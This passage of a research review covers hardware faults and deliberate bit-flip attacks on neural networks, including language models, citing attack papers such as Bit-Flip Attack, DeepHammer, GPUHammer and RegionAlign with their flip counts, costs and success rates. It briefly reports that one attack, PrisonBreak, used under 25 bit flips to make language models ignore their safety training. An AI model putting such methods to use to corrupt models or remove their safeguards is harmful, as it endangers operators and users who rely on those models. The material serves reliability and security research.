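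A convolution can also be computed in several ways, and the choice affects the pattern. Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Reliability of Alternative Convolution Implementations for Deep Learning Applications*, compared three methods on a newer GPU. One rearranges the data into an ordinary matrix multiplication (GEMM), one uses the fast Fourier transform (FFT), and Winograd's method replaces some multiplications with additions. For each method, the team injected 16,000 faults into a single thread and 16,000 into a whole warp. It needed ten shapes to describe the results:

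| Shape | GEMM, thread | GEMM, warp | FFT, thread | FFT, warp | Winograd, thread | Winograd, warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single point | 75.75% | 0.37% | 0.75% | 0.01% | 22.69% | 0% |
| Same row | 0.76% | 0% | 0.34% | 0.05% | 14.81% | 0.12% |
| Bullet wake | 20.57% | 1.25% | 0% | 0% | 5.96% | 0.14% |
| Skip X (values at a fixed spacing in the stored output) | 0.1% | 20.82% | 3.13% | 1.54% | 17.75% | 15.34% |
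| Single block (10 to 64 adjacent values in one channel) | 1.56% | 63.31% | 17.65% | 11.3% | 2.14% | 5.12% |
| Separate blocks in one channel | 0% | 0% | 1.27% | 0.38% | 0.06% | 4.33% |
| Full channel (over 70% of its values) | 0% | 0.1% | 68.19% | 70.5% | 2.89% | 9.21% |
| Blocks in several channels | 0.03% | 13.93% | 1.33% | 8.9% | 0.09% | 9.96% |
| Shattered channel (a bullet wake plus irregular errors in at least one channel) | 0% | 0.19% | 2.04% | 5.76% | 15.11% | 59.06% |
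| Random | 1.23% | 0.03% | 5.30% | 1.56% | 18.50% | 5.72% |

In the GEMM method, each thread computes one output value, so a fault in one thread usually corrupts a single value and a fault in a warp corrupts a block of values. The FFT method computes with frequencies, each of which contributes to every position in a channel, so even a fault in one thread usually corrupts most of a channel. "Skip X" errors, which occur at regular intervals in the stored output, also come from a single fault.

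The team then inserted these error patterns into three image classifiers. With GEMM, the single-thread patterns caused misclassification in 20% to 36% of trials, depending on the network, and the whole-warp patterns in 76% to 83%. These rates apply only when a fault has corrupted the layer's output, which happened in 24% and 30% of GEMM injections. The team reported thread and warp faults separately because it knew of no published data on how often each kind occurs. The equal mix in the beam study also lacks support from such data.

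Part of the harm came from extreme values, so Bolchini and colleagues also tested clipping, which forces every value into its normal range. With clipping, single wrong values caused misclassification in less than 3% of cases, but full-channel errors still did so in 57% to 64% of cases with FFT and Winograd. Full-channel errors also contain many more wrong values, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the spatial pattern from the effect of the number of wrong values.

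### Language models on GPUs

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected faults at the instruction level into six language models running on an NVIDIA A100, flipping bits in the registers that instructions read. The models came from the GPT2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They were tested on tasks that included predicting words, summarizing text and solving math problems. A single flip caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs on average. Eight flips at independently chosen places did so in 85.6% of runs, and crashes made up most of the increase.

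The team traced 200 silent errors back to the instructions involved. In 89% of them, a number was wrong. In one example, a bit flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷, which distorted later calculations. In the other 11%, an address was wrong, so the GPU read from or wrote to the wrong place in memory. A misdirected write can damage two places because it overwrites one value and fails to update another.

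Bit position mattered much as it does for stored weights. Flips in bit 30, the highest exponent bit of an FP32 number, caused silent errors in up to about 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. The effect also depended on which part of the network was hit. In the smallest Qwen3 model, faults that corrupted the output of the final layer, which scores the possible next words, changed the answer in more than 18% of cases. For the normalization layers, which rescale values, the share was generally below 2%.

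These experiments changed one thread's register at a time, even when they injected several faults. They therefore omit the scheduler faults that corrupted whole tiles in the beam experiments, and may understate the harm from real particle strikes, as single bit flips did for YOLOv3.

### Defective processors that repeat an error

A manufacturing defect or wear can make one circuit produce wrong results repeatedly. Such a fault is accidental and has a single physical site, but it is not a soft error because the hardware is damaged. Some defects are always active, while others are active only under certain temperatures, voltages or workloads.

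In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 6,000 such defects in the design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. A defect in a tensor core produced 3 × 3 patches of wrong values, all with the same bit flipped. A defect in a cache line corrupted a whole matrix row. A defect in an ordinary arithmetic unit left most results correct but occasionally caused very large errors.

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, measured the patterns on a larger scale. They simulated a data-centre GPU, reduced to two SMs, at the level of logic gates and held one signal at a time permanently at 0 or 1. Across 63 small test programs, about 25,000 cases ended in silent errors, with about 600 million wrong values in total. The average was 24,000 wrong values per case, but the programs' outputs varied so much in size that few cases were close to it.

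Defects in control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of an SM's output. Defects in arithmetic units usually affected a smaller share, but these units take up most of the chip's area and so contain most of the possible fault sites. The wrong values tended to recur at regular intervals of 2, 4, 8 or 16 positions, probably because the GPU sends groups of results through the same circuits. An injection test that chooses which values to corrupt independently at random would not reproduce this pattern.

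The wrong values also differed from those a single bit flip would produce. About 51% were zeros, often because a control fault had prevented a calculation and left the output memory in its initial state. In a real program, that memory might contain old data instead. Among the values with flipped bits, excluding infinities and invalid numbers, fewer than 40% had only one flip, and exponent bits flipped least often. A defect can therefore corrupt thousands of values while changing many of them only slightly.

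A recurring fault also spreads errors over time, which matters most in training. A wrong activation is normally discarded after use, but Tyagi and colleagues point out that an error in a weight gradient, the calculated correction to a weight, goes directly into the model's parameters. They cite reports from two large training runs. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent errors, and Google estimated that a silent error occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

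*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) simulated intermittent faults on a single GPU and found that repeating the latest training step after detecting an error limited the damage. This works if the fault has passed by the second attempt. A permanent defect would probably produce the same error again unless the step ran on a different GPU.

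## Where searches find the most damaging bits

Accidental faults occur wherever a particle strikes or a circuit is weak, but an attacker with a copy of the network can search in advance for the bits that would do the most harm if changed. Researchers have published many such searches since 2019, and the results give some idea of where these bits lie.

Any measure of how wrong a network's outputs are can serve as its loss. The gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if a given weight changed slightly. Flipping a given bit changes the weight by a known amount, so

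change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

In an INT8 network with a scale of 0.01, flipping the top bit moves a weight by 1.28, downwards if the bit was 0 and upwards if it was 1. If the flip lowers a weight whose gradient is −0.5, the loss rises by about 0.64. For a weight with a gradient of −0.001, the same flip adds only about 0.001, and if that gradient were positive, the flip would slightly reduce the loss. A search can skip the harmless weights that random flips would also hit.

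The gradient gives only a rough estimate of the damage from a bit flip, because it describes how the loss responds to small changes in a weight, and a flip can change a weight by a large amount. Searches therefore usually measure the actual loss after flipping each of the most promising bits, and compare candidates from different layers.

### Chosen flips and random flips

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) gave the best-known demonstration in *Bit-Flip Attack*. They attacked ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million INT8 weights (93.5 million bits). Before the attack, it sorted photographs into 1,000 classes with 69.5% accuracy. A median of 13 chosen flips over five trials brought its accuracy below 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing, while 100 random flips lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. ResNet-50 has more than twice as many bits but was no safer, needing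 11 flips.

The search must have gained most of its advantage over random flips by choosing the right weights, changing them in the right direction and combining flips that did more harm together. Bit significance cannot explain the gap. One bit in eight is the top bit of its weight, so 100 random flips should include about 12 top-bit flips, nearly as many as the search flipped in total.

Damaging bits are much easier to find in floating-point networks. *Terminal Brain Damage* tested 19 image classifiers with FP32 weights, counting a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits lowered accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. About half the weights were vulnerable in most of the networks, and the share ranged from 40% to 99%. Every network also had at least one weight in which a single flip lowered accuracy by over 90%. The paper tested every bit only in its eight smallest networks.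 For the largest ones, it sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the highest exponent bit, which probably makes those estimates slightly low.

This finding seems to contradict an earlier result cited in *Terminal Brain Damage*. Qin and colleagues corrupted 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million parameters at random, and the network lost at most 5% accuracy. An FP32 network of the same size in *Terminal Brain Damage* had a harmful bit in 47% of its weights, so about 1.5% of all its bits were harmful. If each of the 2,600 errors had been one random flip in such a network, about 38 would have been harmful, and the small loss would be hard to explain. The earlier test probably used a less vulnerable number format or a milder kind of error. The format matters, because storing the weights of small digit-reading networks with fewer bits reduced the share of vulnerable weights from about 50% to 1% or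 2%.

*Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (Levy, Benedek and Sharif, 2024), a small preprint, raises some doubt about the 50% figure. It tested a floating-point VGG network that read handwritten digits. One chosen flip removed 82% of the network's accuracy. The random baseline also flipped the most significant bits of weights, apparently the highest exponent bits, but single random flips did no measurable damage in 15 trials. If 42% of such flips were harmful, as *Terminal Brain Damage* estimated for a VGG network on photographs, the chance of 15 harmless flips would be about 1 in 3,500. The preprint does not discuss this disagreement. Perhaps many of the digit-reading network's weights hardly affected such a simple task.

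### Language models

Published attacks suggest that large language models are no harder to damage than smaller networks, although many researchers expected their billions of weights and redundancy to protect them. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reports that GenBFA, a search from 2024, reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 67.3% to 0% by flipping three bits. PrisonBreak, also from 2024, needed fewer than 25 flips to make models ignore their safety training.

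SBFA (2025) needed as few as one bit flip. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) compares SBFA's results on three sets of questions, which test reading comprehension, school mathematics and general knowledge. One flip reduced Llama 3.1 8B's scores to zero on all three, both in INT8 and in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format with the same exponent range as FP32. In INT8, one flip reduced Qwen3-8B's reading and mathematics scores to almost nothing, but the model still scored 0.29 on general knowledge. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model needed two flips.

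SBFA is limited to flips that keep the changed weight within the range of values already in its layer, so the one-flip results don't depend on the extreme values that make floating-point networks so fragile. This makes the damage more surprising than in *Terminal Brain Damage*, where a flip typically turned an ordinary weight into an enormous one.

TFL has a narrower aim, which is to make a model give particular wrong answers to two chosen questions, who the first US president was and which mountain is the highest, without disturbing its other answers. This took between 3 and 14 bit flips, depending on the model and number format. The models kept much, but not all, of their ability on the three test sets.

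### Which layers the chosen bits fall in

Published reports rarely give the location of every flip, but several say which layers the flips fell in:

| Search | Aim | Network | Flips | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues, 2019 | Reduce accuracy to guessing | VGG16 | 15 | 9 in the first six layers |
| Rakin and colleagues, 2019 | Reduce accuracy to guessing | ResNets | varies | Fairly even across layers |
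| T-BFA, 2020 | Put every image in one chosen class | ResNet-20, VGG-11 | about 5 and 3 | Over 90% in the last layer |
| T-BFA, 2020 | Move one class to another and keep the rest correct | ResNet-20, VGG-11 | mostly under 10 | All in the last layer |
| GenBFA, 2024 | Destroy accuracy | Llama 3 8B | 3 | One layer, which the search selects first |

The 2019 VGG16 flips were concentrated in the early layers. The first six layers received nine of the 15 flips, but in the standard design they hold only about 1.1 million weights. If this network had about 14.7 million weights in total, as the small-image version in *Terminal Brain Damage* did, those layers held about 8% of them, and random selection would have put about one flip there on average.

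Rakin and colleagues argued that searches favor early layers because an error there passes through more layers and can grow on the way. They tested this by confining the search to one layer. Twenty bit flips in the first layer reduced VGG16 to 10.06% accuracy on a ten-class task, where guessing gives 10%, but 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.61%. They warned that this explanation may be too simple for other networks. ResNets have shortcuts that carry values past some layers, and the flips found in them showed no preference for early layers.

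The T-BFA results suggest that the last layer seemed safe in 2019 partly because of the search's objective. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that pushes images into a class of the attacker's choice. About three flips made VGG-11 put every image in one class, which also left it with 10% accuracy, and over 90% of the flips in this kind of attack were in the last layer. VGG-11 and VGG16 are different networks, so the comparison is not exact, but a few flips in the last layer can ruin a network of this type. The last layer has separate weights for each class, so it is an obvious place to raise one class's score above the rest. A search designed only to raise the overall loss may not find these flips.

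The last layer of ResNet-20 in its standard form has only 640 weights (64 inputs for each of 10 classes), out of about 270,000 in the network. The T-BFA flips that moved one class to another therefore all fell within about 0.24% of the weights. In INT8, the layer's weights occupy 640 bytes.

A single layer of a language model can be very large. The last layer, the output head, scores every word or word fragment that the model might write next. In Qwen3-8B, the head has 4,096 weights for each of about 150,000 such pieces, or more than 600 million weights, so two flips in it may be hundreds of megabytes apart.

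### Searching the whole network or only part of it

Levy and colleagues compared a search of the whole VGG network with searches confined to one layer. With 15 flips, the whole-network search removed 90% of the network's accuracy and the best single-layer search removed 89%. With 140 flips, both removed 90%. They concluded that searching layer by layer had no advantage. Keeping all the flips in one layer also barely reduced the damage, so the damaging bits in this network did not have to be widely dispersed.

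This evidence is weaker than it looks. The network started at 98.7% accuracy on ten classes, so a 90% loss reduces it to guessing, and neither search could do much more damage. With a single flip, both searches caused an 82% loss, well short of that limit, but a single flip has no spatial arrangement.

A second experiment in the same preprint avoided the limit by allowing only flips that kept each weight within the original range. The total was always 70 flips, which the search chose in one or more rounds. In each round, all the flips had to go into one layer. On the VGG network, the results were:

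| Rounds | Flips per round | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 8% |
| 2 | 35 | 35% |
| 5 | 14 | 67% |
| 10 | 7 | 84% |
| 14 | 5 | 79% |

With one round, all 70 flips had to share a layer, whereas with ten rounds they could fall in up to ten layers. Each new round also recalculated the gradients after the earlier flips, and Levy and colleagues attribute the large improvement to that. They do not report whether the later rounds moved to other layers. A fair test of whether dispersion helped would have kept the ten rounds but required every round to use the same layer.

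Guo and colleagues varied the search range for language models in more detail. The table gives the number of flips needed to produce both wrong answers, and the DeepSeek model's score on the mathematics questions afterwards:

| Part searched | Flips, Qwen3-8B | Flips, DeepSeek 14B | Mathematics score, DeepSeek 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 4 | 9 | 0.62 |
| Last 75% | 4 | 22 | 0.58 |
| Last 50% | 4 | 28 | 0.49 |
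| Last 25% | 4 | 36 | 0.46 |
| Output head only | 4 | 7 | 0.65 |

Qwen3-8B needed the same number of flips whichever part of the model was searched. Another table in the paper gives 3 flips for the head-only search in BF16, so differences of one flip probably mean little. The DeepSeek model needed the fewest flips when the search was limited to the head.

The DeepSeek figures show that the search can miss the smallest set of damaging flips. The last 25% of the network presumably includes the head, so the search that used 36 flips there could have chosen the seven that worked in the head. The search keeps the flip that looks best at each step, so a promising early choice can lead to a poor result. Its flip counts are therefore upper limits on the number needed, and the positions it chooses are not necessarily the best ones.

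For Llama 3.1 8B, the whole-network search needed only 4 flips, compared with 13 for the head alone. But the model scored zero on the mathematics questions after those 4 flips, and 0.65 after the 13 flips in the head. The 4 flips met the formal goal of two wrong answers but failed to leave everything else working, which was the purpose of the attack.

The head is a convenient target but not the only one. When Guo and colleagues excluded the head of Qwen3-8B from the search, the attack still succeeded with 5 flips in BF16 and 17 in INT8. In the image classifiers of the 2020 T-BFA study, protecting the last layer raised the number of flips the attack needed by fewer than 30.

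Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Aegis*, found a similar variety of targets when they ran the ProFlip attack 100 times on a VGG16 classifier, using a different sample of 256 images each time. ProFlip makes a network misread any image containing a special pattern. The best weight to change was in different layers across the runs, but they don't say how often each layer came up. The network also carried their defence, extra exits that let it answer from intermediate layers, so an ordinary VGG16 might give a narrower range of layers.

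### Whether attackers disperse their flips

The 2019 attack limits the number of flips but not the distance between them, and the chosen flips are sometimes far apart. Besides the even spread in ResNets, the clearest case is the T-BFA test on a real computer, which stored the weights in pages of 4,096 bytes. In MobileNet-V2, a small image classifier, 11 flips fell on ten different pages. Two flips in ResNet-20 were near opposite ends of the stored weights, but the two flips in VGG-11 were on neighbouring pages. These positions depended on both the search and which of the computer's memory cells could be flipped.

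Many of the other attacks concentrate their bit flips. Wang and colleagues describe two attacks, TBT and TA-LBF, that flip bits only in the final layer. They describe ProFlip as selecting one weight and flipping bits within it, so the target layer can change from run to run, but each run's flips are as close together as possible. Karamat and colleagues describe an attack that replaces blocks of 128 weights in GPT-2, an early language model. It reduced accuracy from 78% to below 5% within nine replacements. The changes are clustered within each block, although the blocks may be far apart.

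Attackers scatter their faults in some attacks on image classifiers that aim for total collapse, but this pattern doesn't describe attacks in general. Attacks that control a particular answer often work through the last layer, and in the strongest language-model results one bit flip is enough, so there is nothing to scatter.

### How much the flip counts depend on the test

The number of flips these attacks need can vary considerably between trials on the same network, although headlines usually give a single figure, such as 13 for ResNet-18. In the 2019 study, each trial used a different random sample of images to calculate the gradients. Five trials on an 8-bit ResNet-32 took 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips, and five on a 4-bit ResNet-44 took between 14 and 50. One of the T-BFA attacks on ResNet-34 took an average of 40 flips over only three trials, with a standard deviation of 30.

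The number of flips needed also varies between copies of the same design. An 8-bit ResNet-20 needed 7 to 17 flips in 2019. When Rakin and colleagues ran the same attack for comparison in 2020, their 8-bit ResNet-20 needed 28. They do not explain the difference. The two networks had slightly different accuracies before the attack, so they were probably trained separately, and the second count may come from a single trial.

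Choices made before training can matter even more. *Terminal Brain Damage* compared two versions of a small digit-recognition network that differed only in their activation function, and so in how each layer treats negative values. With ReLU, the usual function, 50% of the weights were vulnerable, because ReLU hides the effect of many corrupted weights. With PReLU, which lets negative values through, 99% were vulnerable. A third function, ReLU6, which also caps large values, reduced the vulnerable share of a larger network's weights from 47% to 3%. Researchers who compare fault patterns across networks with different activation functions could easily mistake the effect of the function for an effect of the pattern.

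Many studies count the flips needed to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. This is a poor target because a network can reach that level in different ways, which may take very different numbers of flips. On a ten-class test, for example, a network that answers at random and one that gives every image the same answer both score 10%. In the 2020 comparison on ResNet-20, the 2019 attack needed 28 flips, but the attack that put every image in one chosen class reached roughly the same accuracy with 4, so 28 was far from the minimum.

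The count also ignores how accuracy falls before it reaches 10%. A medical or driving system would be unusable long before then, and one set of flips may cause serious harm much earlier than another that also ends at 10%. Once both have reached that level, their accuracy no longer differs, as in Levy and colleagues' comparison of one layer with the whole network.

A complete collapse is also easy to notice. Guo and colleagues point out that SBFA and GenBFA make a model produce obvious nonsense, which would alert its users. SilentStriker, another attack from 2025, used 50 flips to cut Qwen3-8B's scores to between 0.03 and 0.11 while keeping its sentences fluent. That is 50 times as many flips as SBFA used, but SilentStriker might do more harm in practice because users could go on trusting the answers.

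## Which fault patterns physical attacks can produce

Most of the searches in the last section treat every bit of a network as available. A real attacker is limited to the bits that a physical method can reach, and the methods differ widely in how much of the hardware they disturb. The costs and success rates in this table are estimates by Liu and colleagues, who took the costs from retail prices and the rates from individual experiments:

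| Method | What one disturbance reaches | Control over individual bits | Equipment cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitch | Usually the whole chip, for a moment | Indirect, through timing | $50 to $600 | 1.4% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | The part of the chip near the probe | Little | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% |
| Laser | Down to a single bit | High | $500 to over $50,000 | About 100% |
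| Rowhammer | Memory rows near the ones being accessed | Only cells that happen to be weak | No estimate | No estimate |

A voltage or clock glitch briefly disturbs the power supply or the signal that paces the chip, so circuits store results before those results are ready. The attacker can choose when the glitch happens but not where, though the timing can be surprisingly precise. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) ran small INT8 image classifiers on a microcontroller and used voltage glitches to overwrite one byte of a layer's output. This worked in 99.9% to 100% of attempts across three tests, so disturbing the whole chip can produce one of the most compact faults possible. The team had added a signal to the program that marked the start of the target calculation, and an attacker without that signal would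 probably do worse. The gap between these rates and the 1.4% in the table shows how much success depends on the set-up.

An attacker has to open the chip's package before using a laser. Controlling a single bit becomes harder as cells shrink, but according to Liu and colleagues, experiments have done it on 90 nm chips and, with some limitations, on 45 nm chips. The laser attacks on neural networks that Hommes and colleagues list all targeted small microcontrollers, so they are weak evidence of what a laser could do to the much denser chips that run large models.

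### Rowhammer can reach distant pages but only weak cells

Rowhammer needs no special equipment, because ordinary software can make the repeated accesses that drain charge from cells in nearby rows. An operating system can put each 4,096-byte page of a network's weights almost anywhere in memory, so an attacker who can influence that placement can reach pages from several layers.

However, *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) explains that the positions of weak cells are mostly fixed in each memory module and differ between modules, even from the same manufacturer. To change a particular bit, the attacker needs the page containing it to land where a weak cell lies at that bit's exact position and flips in the needed direction.

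DeepHammer was an early demonstration that this is possible for INT8 networks. On a computer with DDR3, an older type of memory, Yao and colleagues reduced the accuracy of 12 combinations of network and data set to about the level of guessing, using 2 to 24 bit flips for each. After preparation, every attack took less than ten minutes.

The memory was very vulnerable, with about 600,000 flippable cells, so the hardware limits made little difference. ResNet-20 needed 21 flips, compared with 20 in a calculation that allowed any bit to flip. When the team assumed that only 1% of the flippable cells were available, the attack left ResNet-20 at 15.75% accuracy rather than the intended 10%, and at 0.1% the attack failed. ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 weights, which fill 66 memory pages, so there were few chances to match a sensitive bit to a flippable cell. The accuracy of two larger networks,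 AlexNet and VGG-11, still collapsed at 0.1%.

In at least some cases, the flips were far apart. One set of 13 flips in VGG-16 fell on 13 different pages. Nine were in the first 20 pages, but the furthest was on page 3,720, about 15 megabytes from the first. The flips were spread out partly because the search allowed only one per page. Yao and colleagues point out that many of the most influential bits share a page, and that using several flips per page would have made the attack more efficient.

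### How many flips one page allows

More than 60% of the vulnerable pages in the DeepHammer tests had at least two flippable cells, so the one-flip rule may seem unnecessary. The difficulty is finding a page where both flippable cells match the bits that the attacker wants. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reports 34 flips in one DDR3 page of 32,768 bits. If every page had n flippable cells in random positions, and half of them flipped in each direction, the expected number of pages that match k chosen bits would be about

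N × (n / 65,536)^k

where N is the number of pages available. A 128-megabyte block of memory has 32,768 pages. With n at 34, about 17 of them would match one chosen bit, but the expected number that match two is only 0.009. The attacker would need a block more than 100 times larger to expect a single match. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* assumes one flip per page in its later experiments for this reason.

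This limit applies to flips the attacker chooses. A page can easily have several flips if the attacker accepts whichever ones occur, and may have them even if the attacker does not want them. *ROBBIN* (2026) cites an estimate that 0.05% of cells are vulnerable, which would be about 16 per page, and notes that a memory row typically holds two pages. It criticises earlier attacks for ignoring the full set of flips a given device produces. Among these attacks, TBT needed 84 freely chosen flips in ResNet-20 and ProFlip needed 12.

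Yao and colleagues found that extra flips made DeepHammer less effective, and they developed a method to suppress them on their DDR3 machine. *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes an attack through memory shared by a processor and its built-in graphics unit. The attacker starts from the flips that the memory can produce and plans the change to the network around all the flips in the chosen locations, rather than suppressing the extra ones. The attacker chooses the pages, but the hardware determines where the flips occur within each page. The flips may therefore be scattered across the network while forming small groups within pages.

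### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands on GPUs

For years, published Rowhammer attacks targeted CPU main memory, while most large networks ran on GPUs with their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction turned off. They found only eight flips across four banks, with no more than one in any row. A single flip in the highest exponent bit of a float16 weight reduced accuracy by 56% to 80% across five image classifiers.

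Eight flips in four banks correspond to about one flippable cell in every 64 megabytes. At that density, an attacker has very little choice of bits, and an attack that needs 13 particular flips would be very unlikely to work. The flips were still dangerous because so many float16 weights have a damaging bit in the same position.

Later work removed much of this limit. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists three other attacks on the A6000 that produced 18, 45 and 758 flips per gigabyte. Its own attack produced about 114,000 on the same card and about 73,000 to 378,000 across four card models. The best published attack on DDR4, a common type of main memory, reached 550,000. But even the highest GPU figure works out to only about 1.4 flippable cells per 4,096 bytes, so two chosen flips close together would still be hard to obtain.

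The new counts are large enough to test whether Rowhammer flips cluster. On the A5000, the most vulnerable card, the reported rates imply about 94,000 flips in the four banks tested, which hold 256 megabytes, or 16.8 million 16-byte words. The formula used earlier for random coincidences, n²/2N, predicts about 270 words with two flips. Lin and colleagues found 306, so at the scale of a 16-byte word the flips look almost randomly scattered. By contrast, 23% of the neutron errors in HBM2 memory affected several bits of a single byte.

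With this many flips, two sometimes land in the same word by chance, and SECDED cannot correct two flips in one word. With error correction on, these double flips crashed the A6000 about once an hour.

### Electromagnetic pulses on a small AI chip

*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026) tested single electromagnetic pulses on a USB device that runs image classifiers. The device's chip measures about 8 by 8 mm, and the coils that produced the pulses were 1 mm and 4 mm wide. Such a pulse is more local than a voltage glitch but affects a much larger area than a particle strike. The smaller coil is about 5,000 times as wide as the 0.19-micrometre gap between the closest vulnerable transistors on the 22 nm test chip described earlier.

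After about 16,000 exploratory trials, the team identified two sensitive spots roughly 7 mm apart, while pulses near the centre tended to make the device hang. They then tested one of the two spots with the 1 mm coil, using 256 trials for each row of this table:

| Network | Time of pulse | Little or no change | Small accuracy change | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
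| ResNet-18 | During use | 57% | Under 1% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | During use | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | During use | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | Before use | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | Before use | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | Before use | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

In a lasting collapse, accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until the team reloaded the model. Pulses caused collapses about as often when the device was idle as when it was in use, so the damage must have been in something the device had stored.

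Kučerák and colleagues suggest that the pulses changed the weights, the compiled instructions or the chip's settings, but which of these changed remains unclear because the device has no published way to read its internal state. One pulse may have changed thousands of weights or a single setting that every calculation depends on. The rates are also specific to one spot, which the team chose because it produced many faults and relatively few crashes, so pulses elsewhere on the chip would probably reduce accuracy less.

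### Moving sensitive weights to where a pulse can land

A search for the most damaging bits may find them in several distant parts of memory, but one pulse affects only one area. In *RegionAlign*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) asked whether a malicious supplier could get around this limit by changing where the weights are stored, but not their values, before publishing a model.

This is possible because the order of a network's internal channels is mostly arbitrary. Suppose that a layer adds up two channels:

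output = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2

If the supplier stores channel 2 first and reorders the matching weights in both layers, the output becomes v_2 h_2 + v_1 h_1. The sum is the same, but the weights now occupy different places in memory.

Wang and colleagues tested this in simulation on six language models and three models that also read images, all with INT8 weights. For each model, they fixed 12 target regions of 4,096 consecutive weights. They compared the original order, a random permitted order and an order chosen to make one region fragile. In each case, a search could pick up to 16 flips inside the region. Before any flips, the chosen order changed perplexity by at most 0.03 and scores on the question sets by at most 1.41 points, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal it.

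In one of the largest effects, a single flip raised the perplexity of StableLM2-1.6B from 11.53 to 68.29, while the most damaging flip available under either of the other orders left it near 11.5. In another, four flips cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on a general-knowledge test from about 59% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

These examples come from the most favourable of the 12 regions for each model and task. The chosen order had a clear advantage in 0 to 6 of the 12 regions, depending on the model and task. With 16 flips allowed, it had this advantage in 39 of the 216 regions (18%) across all 18 combinations of model and task. The team counted an attack as successful if it doubled the perplexity or halved the score. There were only 15 regions where the chosen order met this standard and the other two orders did not.

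The experiment shows that parameter layout can determine how much harm a local fault does, but it does not show that several flips do more harm together than apart. In 149 of 156 cases, the search flipped the top bit of a weight near zero. All the INT8 weights in a row share a scale, so this flip makes a tiny weight about as large as the largest in its row. In one StableLM2 region, the chosen order replaced a row whose largest weight was 0.11 with one whose largest weight was 1.10, so the same kind of flip changed a weight about ten times as much. The advantage of the chosen order therefore came largely from moving a more sensitive row into the region, and less from gathering many scattered bits together.

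The team also tried real pulses on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer for robots and similar devices, which held Qwen2.5-1.5B in its DRAM. Only 12 of 2,500 attempts changed any stored weights. Each of the 12 produced a burst that affected between 8 and 112 weights, and none hit the intended tensor. Wang and colleagues explain that their equipment could not time pulses precisely enough to steer one onto the target. The target region was only 4,096 of the model's roughly 1.5 billion bytes, so 12 unsteered bursts had almost no chance of hitting it. An attacker therefore cannot rely on luck, but the experiment did not test how well a better-timed pulse would do.

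The bursts flipped 2,596 bits in total, or over 200 per burst on average, with nearly equal numbers from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. The simulated attack flipped at most 16 bits, all deliberately chosen. Its target region followed the order of the stored weights, which may not be neighbours on the chip. Nobody has yet shown that one real pulse can corrupt a prepared region of this kind, and a random burst there might do more or less damage than a few chosen flips.

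### The cost of a second fault

Hommes and colleagues used only one fault at a time. Their attack first prepares a network so that one unusual value inside it triggers a chosen wrong answer, then uses a physical fault to produce that value. A trigger made of several faults might be harder to detect, but they left it to future work because the success rates of the separate faults multiply and the faults must be tightly coordinated.

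If k faults succeed independently, each with probability p, they all succeed in the same run with probability p^k. One of the team's electromagnetic attacks worked in 13% of attempts, so two such faults would succeed together in about 1.7% of runs and four in about 0.03%. The team's best voltage glitches worked at least 99.9% of the time, so two would succeed together in at least 99.8% of runs. The first reason is therefore much stronger for the team's electromagnetic pulses than for its voltage glitches, if the glitches can be close enough together in time.

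The team ran into the timing problem when testing a defence that copies each value twice and compares the results. None of 500 single pulses got past it. Getting past it would have required two strong pulses within 400 nanoseconds, but their equipment needed at least 800 nanoseconds between pulses to regain full strength. This limit is specific to their equipment, since they mention another pulse generator that allows gaps of only 10 nanoseconds.

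Both problems are less severe for faults in stored weights, which last until the weights are reloaded and so do not have to occur in the same run. At a success rate of 13%, an attacker would need about 59 attempts on average to cause two faults at once, but only about 15 to cause them one after the other. This persistence let DeepHammer accumulate flips over several minutes on as many as 24 pages.

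An attacker using electromagnetic pulses would benefit less. On the Neural Compute Stick 2, between 12% and 40% of pulses made the device fail, and restarting it would erase any existing weight faults. On the Jetson, each additional successful pulse would probably add another uncontrolled burst. Lasers can be aimed more precisely, which avoids that problem, but early laser attacks on small networks needed 5 to 15 faults and became less effective as the networks grew.

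The spatial pattern of a real attack therefore depends heavily on the tool. Rowhammer can realistically flip 13 chosen bits on 13 separate pages of vulnerable memory, but the pulses on the Jetson could not have produced that pattern.

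## What arrangement changes when the number of flips is fixed

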